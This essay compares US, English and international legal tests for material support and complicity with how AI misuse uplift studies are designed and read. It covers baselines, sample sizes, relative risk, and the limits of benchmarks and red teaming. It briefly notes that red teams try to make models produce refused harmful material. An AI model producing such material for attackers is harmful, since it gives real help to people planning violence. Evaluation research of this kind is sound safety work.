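# Legal standards of material support and the design of AI misuse uplift evaluations

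## What is an uplift evaluation, and what do lawyers mean by material support?

An uplift evaluation tests how much an AI model adds to what a person can do. The task can be as ordinary as writing a report, but the term is mostly used for serious misuse, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. AI companies use the results to help decide which safeguards a model needs. Material support is an older term from US terrorism law for certain kinds of help that it is a crime to give to terrorists. Researchers who run uplift evaluations and lawyers who argue material support cases both work on versions of the question of whether the help a person received mattered to the harm they did or might do.

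One account of a recent crime includes both a human supplier and an AI program. On May 17, 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus detonated a car bomb at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The explosion killed him, injured many other people and destroyed the clinic building. In early June, federal agents arrested Daniel Jongyon Park, of Kent, Washington, and prosecutors charged him with providing and attempting to provide material support to terrorists. According to the Justice Department's press release on the arrest, *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*, Park shared Bartkus's extremist views, shipped him large quantities of a chemical precursor for explosives, and stayed at his home for two weeks that winter.

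The release also says that records from an AI chat application show Bartkus used it to research explosives three days before Park arrived. OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (2025) attributes the same detail to the criminal complaint. The release does not name the application or its maker, and it announces a charge only against Park. Mallin and Sarnoff's *Alleged accomplice in California fertility clinic bombing dies in federal custody* (2025) reports that Park died on June 24, weeks after the arrest and before any trial, so all of this remained allegation.

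Park's alleged help is easy to describe because a shipment has a weight and a date. The chat program's contribution is much harder to determine. Bartkus asked it questions, but the release does not describe the answers, and even a full transcript would not show whether he learned anything he couldn't have found through an ordinary web search. Researchers designed uplift studies to answer that kind of question, but for groups of people rather than individuals.

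### How an uplift study works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an AI model helps people repair a bicycle. The researcher recruits 200 adults who have never done it and randomly assigns them to two groups of 100. Each person gets two hours to fix an identical bicycle with the same broken gear. Both groups may search the web, but one may also use the model, while the other may not use any AI. A mechanic who does not know who was in which group then checks whether the gears shift. Twenty people succeed in the web-only group and 30 in the group with the model.

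The baseline, meaning the tools the comparison group may use, is web search, and the outcome is a working gear. The uplift is the difference between the groups' success rates, which is 10 percentage points. Researchers can also report it as a relative risk, the success rate with the model divided by the success rate without it, which is 1.5 here. Because participants got the model at random, the two groups should be about equally patient and good with their hands, so a large enough difference can be attributed to the model.

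With 100 people in each group, the usual 95% confidence interval for a ten-point gap runs from about −2 to 22 points, so the researcher could not rule out that the model had no effect. The same success rates in groups of 1,000 would narrow the range to between 6 and 14 points. Few real studies are that big. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who run uplift studies and discussed 16 of the studies with them. The median study had 110 participants, and the smallest had under 20. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a laboratory trial by the AI company Anthropic with a sample of eight. If a study that small finds no significant uplift, that is weak evidence that there is none.

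The choice of baseline matters as much as the number of people. If the researcher took web search away from the comparison group, perhaps only 5 of its 100 members would fix the gear. The uplift would then be 25 points and the relative risk 6, with the same model and the same bicycle. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes the baseline in its definition of harmful capability uplift, which is the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, researchers often let the comparison group use the internet but no AI tools. It is getting harder to keep AI out of the comparison group, because search engines now include AI-generated material and participants can ask a chatbot about the task at home. When either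 happens, the comparison group gets some of the help being tested, and a model that does help will tend to look less useful than it is.

Ratios need care too. A rise from 2 successes in 100 to 3 in 100 also gives a relative risk of 1.5, though it adds only one successful person per hundred. If nobody in the comparison group succeeds, the ratio's denominator is zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the resulting infinity as a warning sign that the model has made possible something that was impossible before. That is reasonable for a task that is truly out of reach without the model, but zero successes in a small sample is weak evidence that the task is out of reach. A group of 100 people with no successes is still compatible with a true success rate of about 3%.

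Real studies follow the bicycle pattern closely. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave 157 people a series of hacking challenges, half of them with AI tools and half without. In *AI and the future of work*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a similar but harmless trial, a pilot study of how much AI models speed up common workplace tasks. When the concern is a weapon, researchers cannot ask volunteers to build one, so they substitute a safe task that requires similar abilities. It is usually uncertain how well success at the safe task predicts success at building the weapon.

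"Uplift" implies improvement, but some human uplift studies find none, so Paskov and colleagues call the name a misnomer. For the same reason, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) prefers the neutral "treatment effect", which can be positive, negative or zero. That paper also cautions against a second, looser use of "baseline" to mean a measurement of the same participants before they get the model. People improve with practice, so a before-and-after comparison would count some of what they learned by themselves as an effect of the model.

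### Why benchmarks and red teaming do not measure uplift

Most testing of AI models involves no such comparison. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that testers put to the model and score, usually by computer. For the bicycle, it might be a written exam on gears, and the model might get 95 out of 100. That score is informative about the model, but a beginner with a wrench may still ask it the wrong question, misread a correct answer, or understand the answer and strip the thread anyway. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a report on a laboratory trial with novices, notes that models now beat human experts on many tests of biological knowledge, but that it remains uncertain whether those scores carry over to a real laboratory.

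In red teaming, testers act as attackers and try to make a model produce harmful material it ought to refuse, to learn how well its safeguards work. Vaccaro and colleagues object that these exercises end once the harmful text appears, without testing whether a user could have done anything with it. Reports on them also rarely compare the results with what a motivated person could manage using web search. A red team might be counted as successful for extracting alarming instructions that have been in public libraries for decades, even though the model added nothing.

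Both methods are still useful, and far cheaper than a trial with human participants. A model that cannot produce a correct answer even when an expert presses it for one is unlikely to help a beginner much with that problem. Vaccaro and colleagues would include some of this testing in the uplift study by adding a third condition in which the model attempts the task alone. If the model does as well alone as with a person, the participants may only have been passing along its output.

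### The act, the mental state and the helper

Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for legal practitioners, explains that criminal liability generally requires both a wrongful act and a culpable mental state, such as intent, knowledge or recklessness, in the person who did it. For example, posting a parcel is not in itself a crime, but it can be one if the sender knows that the parcel contains illegal drugs, even though the physical act is the same.

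The guide's example of how much a case can depend on the defendant's mental state is the prosecution of the delivery company FedEx. In 2014 the Justice Department indicted FedEx over its shipments for online pharmacies that allegedly sold controlled drugs without valid prescriptions. Carrying parcels was FedEx's ordinary business, so the difficulty was proving what the company knew and intended. The judge reportedly doubted that prosecutors could prove either that FedEx knew of the illegal drugs or that it intended their illegal distribution. The department dropped the charges four days into the trial without giving a reason.

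Lawyers also distinguish the primary liability of a person who commits a wrong from the secondary liability of a person who helps, such as an accomplice who helps plan a burglary. The required mental state is typically stricter for the helper. To convict someone of aiding and abetting a crime, prosecutors generally have to show that the helper took a deliberate step to further it and wanted it to succeed; knowing about it is not enough. A manufacturer can also be charged as the primary wrongdoer. After a fuel-tank fire in a Ford Pinto killed three people, Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide, arguing that executives had known of the defect and disregarded it, but the jury acquitted the company.

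In a criminal case, the state must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, and a conviction can mean prison. In a civil case, an injured person sues, usually for money, and generally need only show that the claim is more likely true than not. Someone who helps a wrongdoer can also be liable in a civil case, but there too the Supreme Court has required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing" before a company shares liability for a terrorist attack.

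Bartkus bombed the clinic, and the government alleged that Park helped. The material support laws make such help a crime in itself, so prosecutors charged Park with providing support, not with the bombing. The maximum penalty was 15 years in prison.

### Two meanings of "material"

In the terrorism statutes, "material support" covers several kinds of help. A Justice Department complaint against four people accused of conspiring to support the Islamic State cites the statutory definition, which includes property, services and currency. The definition also includes training and expert advice. It sets no minimum amount, so a person with the required mental state can commit the offense by giving only fifty dollars.

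Elsewhere, "material" describes the amount of help, and a trivial amount is not enough, whatever kind of help it is. The recent California and New York laws on frontier AI (the most capable models) use "materially contribute" to describe the part a model must play in causing a catastrophe. Some AI companies' safety frameworks use "material uplift" to mean uplift large enough to trigger extra safeguards. Active Site similarly describes its trial as measuring whether AI models "materially increase" the skills of novices.

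Although both terms use the word "material", evidence of material uplift does not establish material support, or vice versa. A model can greatly raise people's success rate without anyone having committed an offense, and someone can be convicted of material support even if their help made little difference to what the terrorists could do.

### What courts ask about help

Four questions about the help itself recur across these bodies of law: how much help the wrongdoer received, whether the wrongdoer could have got the same thing elsewhere, whether the helper tailored it to a particular crime or offered it to everyone, and whether it taught the wrongdoer how to do something or only passed on information.

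An uplift study bears on the first two together, because it measures how much help the model gives beyond the baseline. It can also bear on the last if the researchers choose the task well. A written quiz mostly tests information, whereas *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) had participants carry out a laboratory procedure. Uplift studies usually don't test whether help was aimed at a crime, since everyone in the treatment group gets the same model for the same task.

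Material support also requires a certain mental state, which no uplift study measures. The laboratory paper describes an AI system's capabilities as neutral in themselves and risky only through the intentions and actions of the person using them. Trial participants are volunteers following the researchers' instructions, so their intentions reveal little about a real attacker's. The developer's state of mind doesn't affect the result either, since 30 successes against 20 would give the same relative risk whether or not the company had foreseen the misuse.

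## How much help must be given before the law counts it?

The amount of help that makes a helper liable varies widely across bodies of law. The material support statutes set no minimum. An ordinary accomplice must have made the crime at least a little easier. A company sued by victims of a terrorist attack must have given "substantial" assistance, which judges assess by weighing several factors. Courts often require less help when the helper clearly wanted the wrongdoer to succeed.

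### Two statutes with no minimum

Federal law has two main material support offenses, both in Title 18 of the U.S. Code. Section 2339A applies to anyone who provides support knowing or intending that someone will use it to prepare or carry out any of more than thirty listed crimes, including offenses involving biological weapons, chemical weapons and nuclear materials. The section's title, "Providing material support to terrorists," matches the charge against Daniel Park in the Palm Springs case.

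Liability under section 2339B depends on who receives the help. The section prohibits knowingly providing support to a foreign terrorist organization, meaning a group that the Secretary of State has designated as one. The helper must know either that the group is designated or that it engages in terrorism. Prosecutors don't have to show that the helper knew of a planned attack, or that anyone was planning one. The maximum sentence is 20 years, compared with 15 under section 2339A, and under both sections the maximum is life if someone dies as a result.

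Both offenses use the same definition of material support, which covers any property or service except medicine and religious materials. This includes money, training, expert advice, weapons, explosives, lodging, safehouses, false papers, transportation, communications equipment, and people, who can include the helper.

Neither offense requires a minimum amount of support, so a single night's lodging or a lift to the airport can qualify. Both offenses also cover attempts, so sending a parcel that never arrives can be enough. Training must be designed to teach a specific skill, but the text does not require that anyone learn it. A defendant therefore could not avoid liability under either section with an uplift study showing that people given the same help did no better than people without it.

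### Harmless help to a violent group

The leading decision on help that looks harmless is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The Humanitarian Law Project, a human rights organization, wanted to teach members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) to use international law to settle disputes peacefully and to petition bodies such as the United Nations. Its president was also a plaintiff, as were a Tamil physician and five Tamil nonprofits with similar plans for the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam (LTTE), which had fought for an independent state in Sri Lanka. The PKK and LTTE both did political and humanitarian work, but both had also committed many terrorist attacks, and the Secretary of State designated them as foreign terrorist organizations in 1997. Nobody had charged the plaintiffs with anything, but they feared prosecution, and in 1998 they asked a court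 to rule that the government could not apply section 2339B to their plans.

The plaintiffs first argued that when support consists of speech, prosecutors should have to prove an intent to further the group's illegal activities. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six of the nine justices, rejected this because Congress had required knowledge or intent about the use of the support in the neighboring section 2339A but had left that language out of section 2339B. The plaintiffs also argued that words like "training" were too vague. Roberts replied that teaching people to petition the United Nations clearly fell within the statute, even if other cases, such as a geography course, might be harder.

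The Court found the plaintiffs' free speech argument harder to resolve. Whether they could lawfully speak to the PKK depended on what they said, so the government needed a stronger justification than it would for a law about conduct alone. The majority accepted the justification that supporting a terrorist group's peaceful work also helps it commit violence.

Part of the reasoning is that free help frees up money. Suppose a group pays a lawyer $10,000 a year to draft petitions, and an American volunteer offers to do the drafting for nothing. The volunteer may detest violence and take no part in it, but the group could now spend that $10,000 on weapons. For this point, the Court relied on an affidavit in which a State Department official stated that such groups do not reliably separate their charitable funds from the funds they use for violence, and that some had diverted charitable donations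 to arms.

The majority also reasoned that outside support gives a group legitimacy, which makes it easier to recruit and raise money. In its view, the PKK might enter peace talks only to buy time before new attacks, and its petitions to the United Nations might bring in money. Turkey, a NATO ally fighting the PKK, would be unlikely to accept that Americans were helping only with the group's lawful activities.

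Justice Breyer, joined by Justices Ginsburg and Sotomayor, agreed that the statute was not too vague but dissented on free speech grounds. He thought the economic argument fit donations of money, food or computer training far better than lessons in petitioning. In the example above, the volunteer frees $10,000 only if the group would otherwise have paid the lawyer. The government had no evidence that these lessons would free any resources, and its affidavit referred to funds and goods. Breyer also objected that the legitimacy argument had no clear limit, since independent praise of a group, which everyone agreed was legal, would probably legitimize it more than coordinated advocacy would. The record also showed that the "relief" the plaintiffs had in mind was recognition under the Geneva Conventions, not cash.

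The majority answered that demanding such specific proof would be dangerous, because information about terrorist groups is hard to get and Congress had passed a preventive law against aid that makes attacks more likely. These reasons explain why a legislature might act on limited evidence, but they do not establish that every kind of help frees resources. Breyer's criticism is persuasive on that point, since most of the evidence was about money and goods.

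Breyer would have avoided the constitutional problem by reading "material" in one of its dictionary senses, "being of real importance or great consequence." On that reading, someone whose support consisted of speech or association would be guilty only if they knew it was significantly likely to further the group's terrorist aims, or intended it to. Prosecutors would not normally have to prove this for money, weapons or explosives, which are inherently more likely to help. The majority replied that Congress had defined what a defendant must know and had not chosen Breyer's standard.

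Under the majority's reading, evidence about how much a kind of instruction helps terrorists does not matter to guilt in speech cases, though it would have under Breyer's. The economic argument also involves a benefit that uplift studies are not designed to detect. A model that writes a group's fundraising letters could free up money for weapons without showing uplift on any weapons task.

The statute covers only support given to a designated foreign group, under its direction or in coordination with it. The Court's majority said it was not suggesting that Congress could ban independent speech, even speech that benefits such a group, or extend the same prohibition to domestic organizations.

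### Ordinary accomplices

Most crimes have no material support statute, so prosecutors charge the helper as an accomplice. The help must actually assist the crime, but even very slight assistance is enough. The classic American example is *State v. Tally*, which the Alabama Supreme Court decided in 1894. Armed members of the Skelton family had set out after a man named Ross. John Tally, a judge related to them by marriage, learned that someone had telegraphed Ross a warning. Tally wired the telegraph operator in the town where Ross was heading, telling him not to let Ross get away and to say nothing. The operator did not deliver the warning in time, and the Skeltons killed Ross.

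In proceedings to remove Tally from office, the court found him complicit in the murder. His telegram had made the killing easier, and that was enough, even if the Skeltons would probably have killed Ross without it. Nobody could know whether the warning would have saved Ross, but Tally had taken away a chance of survival.

In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court applied a similarly low threshold to a crime with two parts. Justus Rosemond took part in a marijuana sale where the buyer ran off with the drugs and someone on the sellers' side fired at him. Prosecutors charged Rosemond with using a gun in a drug crime, or with aiding whoever had used it. The Court held that helping with the drug sale could count as aiding the whole offense, even if Rosemond had done nothing to help with the gun. But he also had to intend the whole offense to succeed, which meant knowing about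 the gun early enough to back out. The jury instructions had not made that clear, so the Court set aside the appeals court's judgment and sent the case back.

Because so little help is enough, the law relies mainly on mental state to distinguish accomplices from people such as the clerk who unwittingly sells a burglar a crowbar.

Many uplift studies measure something harder to achieve than this small amount of help. If 30 people in each group of the bicycle trial fixed the gear, but those with the model took an hour on average while the others took nearly two, the relative risk would be 1. A study that recorded only success would therefore report no uplift, even though the model made the job easier. A null result from a small study is even weaker evidence against this kind of help, because it usually cannot rule out a modest benefit, which is all that accomplice law requires.

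### The six factors of *Halberstam v. Welch*

In a civil suit for aiding and abetting, the help has to be substantial. The leading case is *Halberstam v. Welch*, which the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., decided in 1983. In 2016 Congress named it as the framework for suits against people who aid acts of international terrorism, and the U.S. Supreme Court described its facts over several pages in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023).

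Bernard Welch, a serial burglar, killed Michael Halberstam during a break-in. Halberstam's estate sued Linda Hamilton, who had lived with Welch for five years while the couple grew rich. Welch had no job, but he went out most evenings and came back with antiques, jewelry and precious metals, some of which he melted into ingots in a furnace in the garage. Hamilton kept the accounts, which showed money coming in but no payments to suppliers. Welch's customers made their checks out to her, and she falsified her tax returns at his direction. She was not at Halberstam's house and may not have known about the killing until later.

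The court held Hamilton liable for Welch's wrong. Under its test, Welch had to have committed a wrong that caused an injury, and Hamilton had to have been generally aware of her role in something illegal and to have knowingly and substantially assisted the wrong. The court considered six factors to decide whether assistance is substantial.

The court first considered the nature of the act assisted, because the same help can matter more to one wrong than to another. A shout of "Kill him!" may matter a lot during an assault but would do nothing for a burglary business. Hamilton provided help that the burglary business needed by turning stolen goods into money that looked legitimate. The court next considered the amount of assistance. She contributed little to any single burglary, but over the years her work became essential to the operation.

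The court also asked whether she was present when the wrong took place. She was not, but her bookkeeping did not require her to be. She had a close relation to Welch, since she shared his home and his business. On her state of mind, the court concluded that she knew he was committing some kind of property crime and intended to help him succeed. The final factor was how long she had helped, which was years. She was liable for the killing as well, because violence is a foreseeable risk of burglary.

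These factors have no scores or cutoffs, and the judges warned against treating them as fixed. An uplift study could inform the first two by showing which stages of a task a model helps with and how much. It would not measure presence or relationship, and it would reveal little about state of mind. It would also capture duration poorly. Most of Hamilton's contribution came from repetition, so a two-hour session with a bookkeeper like her might have shown very little.

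### How *Taamneh* weighed help against knowledge

The Supreme Court had to apply this framework to companies with billions of users. On January 1, 2017, Abdulkadir Masharipov shot and killed 39 people and injured 69 others at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul on behalf of the Islamic State (ISIS). The family of Nawras Alassaf, who was killed in the attack, sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under the 2016 law, which allows claims against anyone who aids and abets such an attack "by knowingly providing substantial assistance."

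The family alleged that ISIS had used the platforms for years to recruit, raise funds and spread propaganda, that recommendation algorithms had shown its videos to likely sympathizers, and that the companies knew of this and did too little to stop it. The case reached the Supreme Court before any trial, so the justices assumed these allegations were true. In a unanimous opinion by Justice Thomas, the Court ruled that the companies still had not aided and abetted the attack.

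Thomas treated "knowing" and "substantial" as parts of one inquiry. The less help a defendant gave, the more evidence a court needs that the defendant consciously took part in the wrong. If the help was direct and extraordinary, a court can more readily infer that the defendant meant to take part. For example, a getaway driver gives direct help to a robbery, and most jurors could infer the driver's intent without a confession. By contrast, a phone company carries drug dealers' calls along with everyone else's, and courts would not normally find that it aids and abets their sales, even if conference calling made a deal easier.

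The platforms were much closer to the phone company. ISIS opened accounts as anyone could, and its videos went through the same algorithms as everyone else's. The companies gave it no special treatment or encouragement, and the family did not allege that ISIS had planned the attack on the platforms or that Masharipov had ever used them. The family mostly complained that the companies had failed to remove ISIS, but identified no legal duty to do so. Their theory would also have made the companies liable for every ISIS attack in the world, and liability that broad would require proof of much more pervasive help.

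The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had let the suit go ahead. In Thomas's view, one of its errors was focusing on how valuable the platforms were to ISIS instead of whether the companies had culpably associated themselves with ISIS's actions. The family's complaint described the platforms as crucial to the group's growth, which in the terms of uplift studies is an allegation of very large uplift. That was not enough without a closer connection to the attack or stronger evidence of intent.

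A separate claim against Google also failed, because the complaint did not say how much support Google had given. Google shared advertising revenue with people who posted videos on YouTube, and the family alleged that it had approved some ISIS videos for the program. For all the Court could tell, Google had approved a single video and paid someone connected with ISIS $50, though that amount could be enough for a conviction under section 2339B.

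The decision leaves room for other outcomes. Thomas suggested that someone who sells sufficiently dangerous goods to a terrorist group might aid and abet a foreseeable attack. He cited an earlier case in which a distributor mailed far more morphine than normal. When the help is that direct, a plaintiff might need less evidence of intent. High uplift on a dangerous task could support such an argument, but the argument would still have to concern help that reached the attacker. Justice Jackson, who joined the opinion, wrote in a concurrence that different allegations or a fuller factual record could lead to a different result.

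### "Substantial effect" in international criminal law

The international criminal tribunals of the 1990s and 2000s also required substantial help, but they defined it by its effect on the crime. In 1998 judges of the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Anto Furundžija, a Bosnian Croat commander who had interrogated a woman while another soldier raped her. They held that an aider and abettor must give practical assistance, encouragement or moral support that has a substantial effect on the commission of the crime. They found that Furundžija's presence and continued questioning had such an effect.

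Under this test, the helper must know that the help assists the crime but does not have to share the main offender's purpose. Prosecutors have to prove more help and less intent than under American accomplice law. The Special Court for Sierra Leone applied the same test to Charles Taylor, the former president of Liberia, and upheld his convictions in 2013. Taylor had supplied arms and ammunition to rebels, and the judges considered how heavily the rebels had relied on those supplies. The statute of the permanent International Criminal Court instead requires the helper to act for the purpose of facilitating the crime, and that provision does not include the word "substantial".

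Of all these tests, "substantial effect" sounds most like something an uplift study could measure. But judges apply it to a crime that has already happened, using evidence about what the perpetrators received and did with it. An uplift study measures the average result for volunteers doing a substitute task. If people with a model succeed 1.5 times as often as people without it, that might help a court understand what the model can contribute, but no tribunal has set a relative risk at which an effect becomes substantial.

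### *Cisco v. Doe* and help that no statute covers

An American case could have tested how the international standard applies to a technology company. In 2011, members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese government has persecuted, sued Cisco Systems. They alleged that Chinese officials wanted a nationwide system for tracking Falun Gong members online, which Chinese engineers lacked the expertise to build. Cisco allegedly won the contract and designed the system partly in California, and officials then used it to identify, arrest and torture thousands of people. The plaintiffs relied mainly on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners bring certain claims for violations of international law. One plaintiff, an American citizen, also sued two executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991.

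In 2023 the Ninth Circuit applied the substantial effect test and found that the alleged help met it. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* on June 23, 2026, without deciding whether the help was substantial. Justice Barrett, writing for six justices, held that courts may not create new rights to sue under the 1789 law, because that power belongs to Congress and such cases interfere with foreign policy. Without a right to sue for the underlying violation, there can be no right to sue for aiding it. The Court left alone the old claims for piracy, offenses against ambassadors and violations of safe conduct.

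The 1991 law does contain a right to sue, but only against someone who "subjects" another person to torture. Barrett read that word as requiring a causal connection between torturer and victim that a helper may not have. Because the text does not mention aiding and abetting, the majority held that the law does not cover it. Justice Sotomayor dissented from both holdings. Justices Kagan and Jackson joined her on the older statute but agreed with the majority's result on the newer one.

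Sotomayor's dissent describes help that might have scored highly on several of the *Halberstam* factors. Cisco allegedly knew what the system was for, promised in its marketing to meet the Communist Party's aims, and kept upgrading the system for years. The suit still failed because neither statute allowed a claim for aiding and abetting. The law firm White & Case, in *U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability* (2026), notes that companies have sometimes paid millions of dollars to settle suits under the Alien Tort Statute and suggests that such settlements may now decrease. By contrast, Congress wrote aiding and abetting into the text of the 2016 terrorism law that the Alassaf family used.

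### The regimes side by side

The table sets out the amount of help and the mental state that each regime requires, and what an uplift result could contribute.

| Regime | Amount of help required | Mental state | What an uplift result could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 2339A (support for listed crimes) | Any amount of a covered kind | Knowing or intending that someone will use it for a listed crime | How useful such help tends to be, which prosecutors do not have to prove |
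| Section 2339B (support for designated foreign groups) | Any amount of a covered kind | Knowing that the group is designated or engages in terrorism | Almost nothing about guilt; it would also miss help that only frees resources |
| Ordinary criminal complicity | Enough to make the crime easier | Intent that the crime succeed | That such help can make a task easier, if the study also records time and effort; a small null result cannot rule this out |
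| Civil suits for aiding international terrorism | Substantial, on six factors weighed together | Conscious and culpable participation, with stronger proof needed when the help is slight or remote | The typical size of the help, but not its link to a particular attack |
| Tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Sierra Leone | A substantial effect on the crime | Knowing that the help assists the crime | Whether such help can have a large effect, but not whether it did in the case at hand |
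| Alien Tort Statute (new claims) and Torture Victim Protection Act | No amount is enough, because no aiding-and-abetting claim exists | Irrelevant for the same reason | Nothing that would allow the claim to proceed |

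## Does it matter that the help was available elsewhere?

Someone who helps a burglar usually cannot escape conviction by proving that a friend was ready to give the same help. Uplift studies, by contrast, give little or no weight to help that people could easily have found with the baseline tools. The law and the studies differ more on this point than on any other. They differ less for crimes and civil wrongs that require the defendant to have caused a harm, because courts then ask what would have happened without the defendant, and a relative risk can partly answer that question.

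### Why a replaceable accomplice is still guilty

Suppose a burglar needs a ladder, and two neighbors, Ann and Bill, own identical ones. Ann knows about the burglary, wants it to succeed and lends her ladder. If she had refused, Bill would have lent his, and the burglary would have happened in the same way at the same time. Ann is still an accomplice, because her ladder made the crime easier, as Judge Tally's telegram did. Courts consider the help the burglar used, even if the same help was available elsewhere.

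The usual explanation comes from the criminal law scholar Sanford Kadish, in his 1985 article "Complicity, Cause, and Blame." Capps, in a University of Chicago dissertation, traces Kadish's answer to a general limit in the common law, the doctrine of intervening causes, under which a person's free and informed choice breaks the chain of causation to anyone who influenced or equipped that person. In Capps's example, if Peter programs a drone to take Violet's wallet, Peter commits theft, because a drone cannot make such a choice. If Peter lends a human thief a pair of gloves, the thief still decides whether to steal, so the law does not treat Peter as having caused the theft. Peter would go free without the rule of complicity, which makes him answerable for the thief's crime without requiring prosecutors to prove that he caused it.

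Kadish did keep the weak causal condition that the help must have been capable of making a difference. If Ann leaves her ladder in the yard and the burglar never notices it, she has not aided the burglary.

This explains why the law does not require Ann to have caused the burglary, but it doesn't fully explain why Bill's ladder should be irrelevant. The other reasons are more practical. If Ann could defend herself by saying that Bill would have helped, Bill could have said the same about Ann had he been the one to help, and no court could convict any helper of a burglar who had many willing friends. The defense would also depend on a guess about what the burglar and Bill would have done if Ann had refused. And Ann's choice was equally bad whether or not Bill was available to help.

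The legal philosopher John Gardner starts from the thought that the world would be best with no wrongs in it, so anyone who can prevent some of them should. He then asks what follows if the wrongs will happen whatever that person does. If only outcomes matter, Ann has little reason to refuse the burglar, since refusing changes nothing. Most people still think she should refuse, and accomplice law reflects the same view.

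The main criticism is that the law treats very unequal helpers alike. Ann is guilty of the same burglary as a locksmith without whom nobody could have opened the door, although results matter a good deal elsewhere in the law, which generally punishes murder more heavily than attempted murder. *The Contribution of Complicity* proposes that English law require assistance or encouragement to make a significant contribution to the crime, but not to be a but-for cause, meaning something without which the crime would not have happened. The but-for test would apply only to people accused of procuring an offense. Other critics would move accomplice law closer to the law of attempts, which punishes people for what they tried to do even if they achieved nothing.

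Under the first proposal, evidence about the size of a contribution would matter more than it does now. Neither proposal would clearly protect Ann, whose ladder the burglar climbed. But the reasons for ignoring Bill are strongest against someone like her, who wanted the burglary to succeed, and weaker against a shop that sold the ladder without knowing what it was for.

### Instructions "four clicks away"

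An English jury heard the argument from availability in *R v Brown* (2011). Between 2003 and 2008, Terence Brown sold CDs that he called the Anarchist Cookbook, after a 1970s book. They held tens of thousands of pages he had downloaded from the internet, including material on bombs and poisons. Prosecutors charged him mainly under section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000, which covers collecting information "of a kind likely to be useful" to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. He also faced two counts of selling and distributing the material.

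According to *Terrorist Cookbook Trial*, a court report by the radio station Heart, Brown testified that he was in debt and wanted to make money. He said terrorists could search the internet for the same material, which was "freely available," and would mistrust a website that asked for a credit card and an address. His barrister told the jury it was absurd to think a terrorist would use the site when bomb-making information was "four clicks away." The prosecution accepted that Brown had no sympathy with terrorists.

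After the jury convicted him, the Crown Prosecution Service's *CPS statement following the conviction of Terence Brown* (2011) stressed that he had made money from instructions that anyone planning an attack could use. *The UK's Orwellian Anti-Terror Laws* (2013), a thread on an Irish discussion site, reproduces a short digest of his appeal against sentence. The Court of Appeal did not find his three-year sentence arguably excessive. The digest notes the very large scale of the business (2,000 discs sold to 32 countries), the years it lasted and the financial motive. Nothing in the digest suggests that the judges treated the material's availability elsewhere as mitigation.

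Juries in England do not give reasons, so the verdict does not show what these jurors thought of the four clicks. But the wording of section 58 makes the argument hard to win. The offense depends on what kind of information the defendant collected, and a bomb recipe remains useful to a bomber however many copies exist. A defendant can plead a reasonable excuse, and at least one other defendant has cited the material's ready availability as part of that defense. Section 58 has no express exception for public information, though some other laws do, including US export controls and the recent frontier AI statutes.

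An uplift study would also distinguish between the individual pages and the collection, which Brown's argument did not. Each page may have been available to anyone, but the collection was not, and the prosecutor told the jury that Brown had put the discs together "painstakingly". Searching, choosing and sorting take time, and a buyer paid $35 to skip that work. A researcher could test how much such a collection helps by giving one group similar discs on a harmless subject and another group web search. If the barrister was right, the two groups would do about equally well, but that result would not have made Brown any less guilty of collecting the information.

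### Donors whose money nobody can trace

Brown's offense did not require an attack. In a civil suit, the plaintiff ordinarily has to connect an injury to the defendant, which is difficult when the defendant is one of many people who gave money.

In 1996 two men shot and killed David Boim, an Israeli-American teenager, at a bus stop near Jerusalem. His parents sued Muhammad Salah and several organizations, alleging that the killers belonged to Hamas and that the defendants had given Hamas money. A jury set damages at $52 million, which the terrorism statute tripled. Nobody had traced any defendant's money to the shooting. The full federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit decided the case in *Boim v. Holy Land Foundation for Relief and Development* (2008).

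The statute did not mention aiding and abetting until Congress added it in 2016. Judge Richard Posner, writing for the majority, reasoned instead that a donation to Hamas could itself count as an act of international terrorism, because it violated the material support law and, like giving a loaded gun to a child, was "dangerous to human life." He then drew on a series of older cases to address causation.

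Two people each carelessly start a fire, and the fires merge and burn down a house that either fire would have destroyed alone. Neither fire is a but-for cause, since the house would have burned without it. Courts still hold both people liable, because otherwise the owner would recover nothing even though both were at fault.

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired carelessly at the same time and one of them hit a third. Nobody could tell whose shot it was, so the chance that each man had caused the injury was 50 percent, just short of the "more likely than not" standard. The California court held both liable. An Oklahoma court went further in 1958. Students had started throwing wooden erasers when their music teacher failed to turn up, and one eraser hit a girl in the eye. One boy apparently threw nothing, but picked erasers up and handed them back to the throwers. The court held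 him liable without any evidence that he had handled the one that hit her.

Posner then imagined a hundred people who each knowingly give $1,000 to a purely terrorist organization, which has another $200,000 from unknown sources. It spends the $300,000 on a variety of attacks, one of which kills an American. If any one donor had given nothing, the organization would still have had $299,000 and the same person would very probably have died, but without all hundred it would have lost a third of its budget. Posner concluded that each donor would be liable for the death, because together they had significantly raised the risk. Earmarking the money for schools or clinics would not shield them from liability, because money given for one purpose frees money for another, as the Supreme Court later accepted in *Humanitarian Law Project*.

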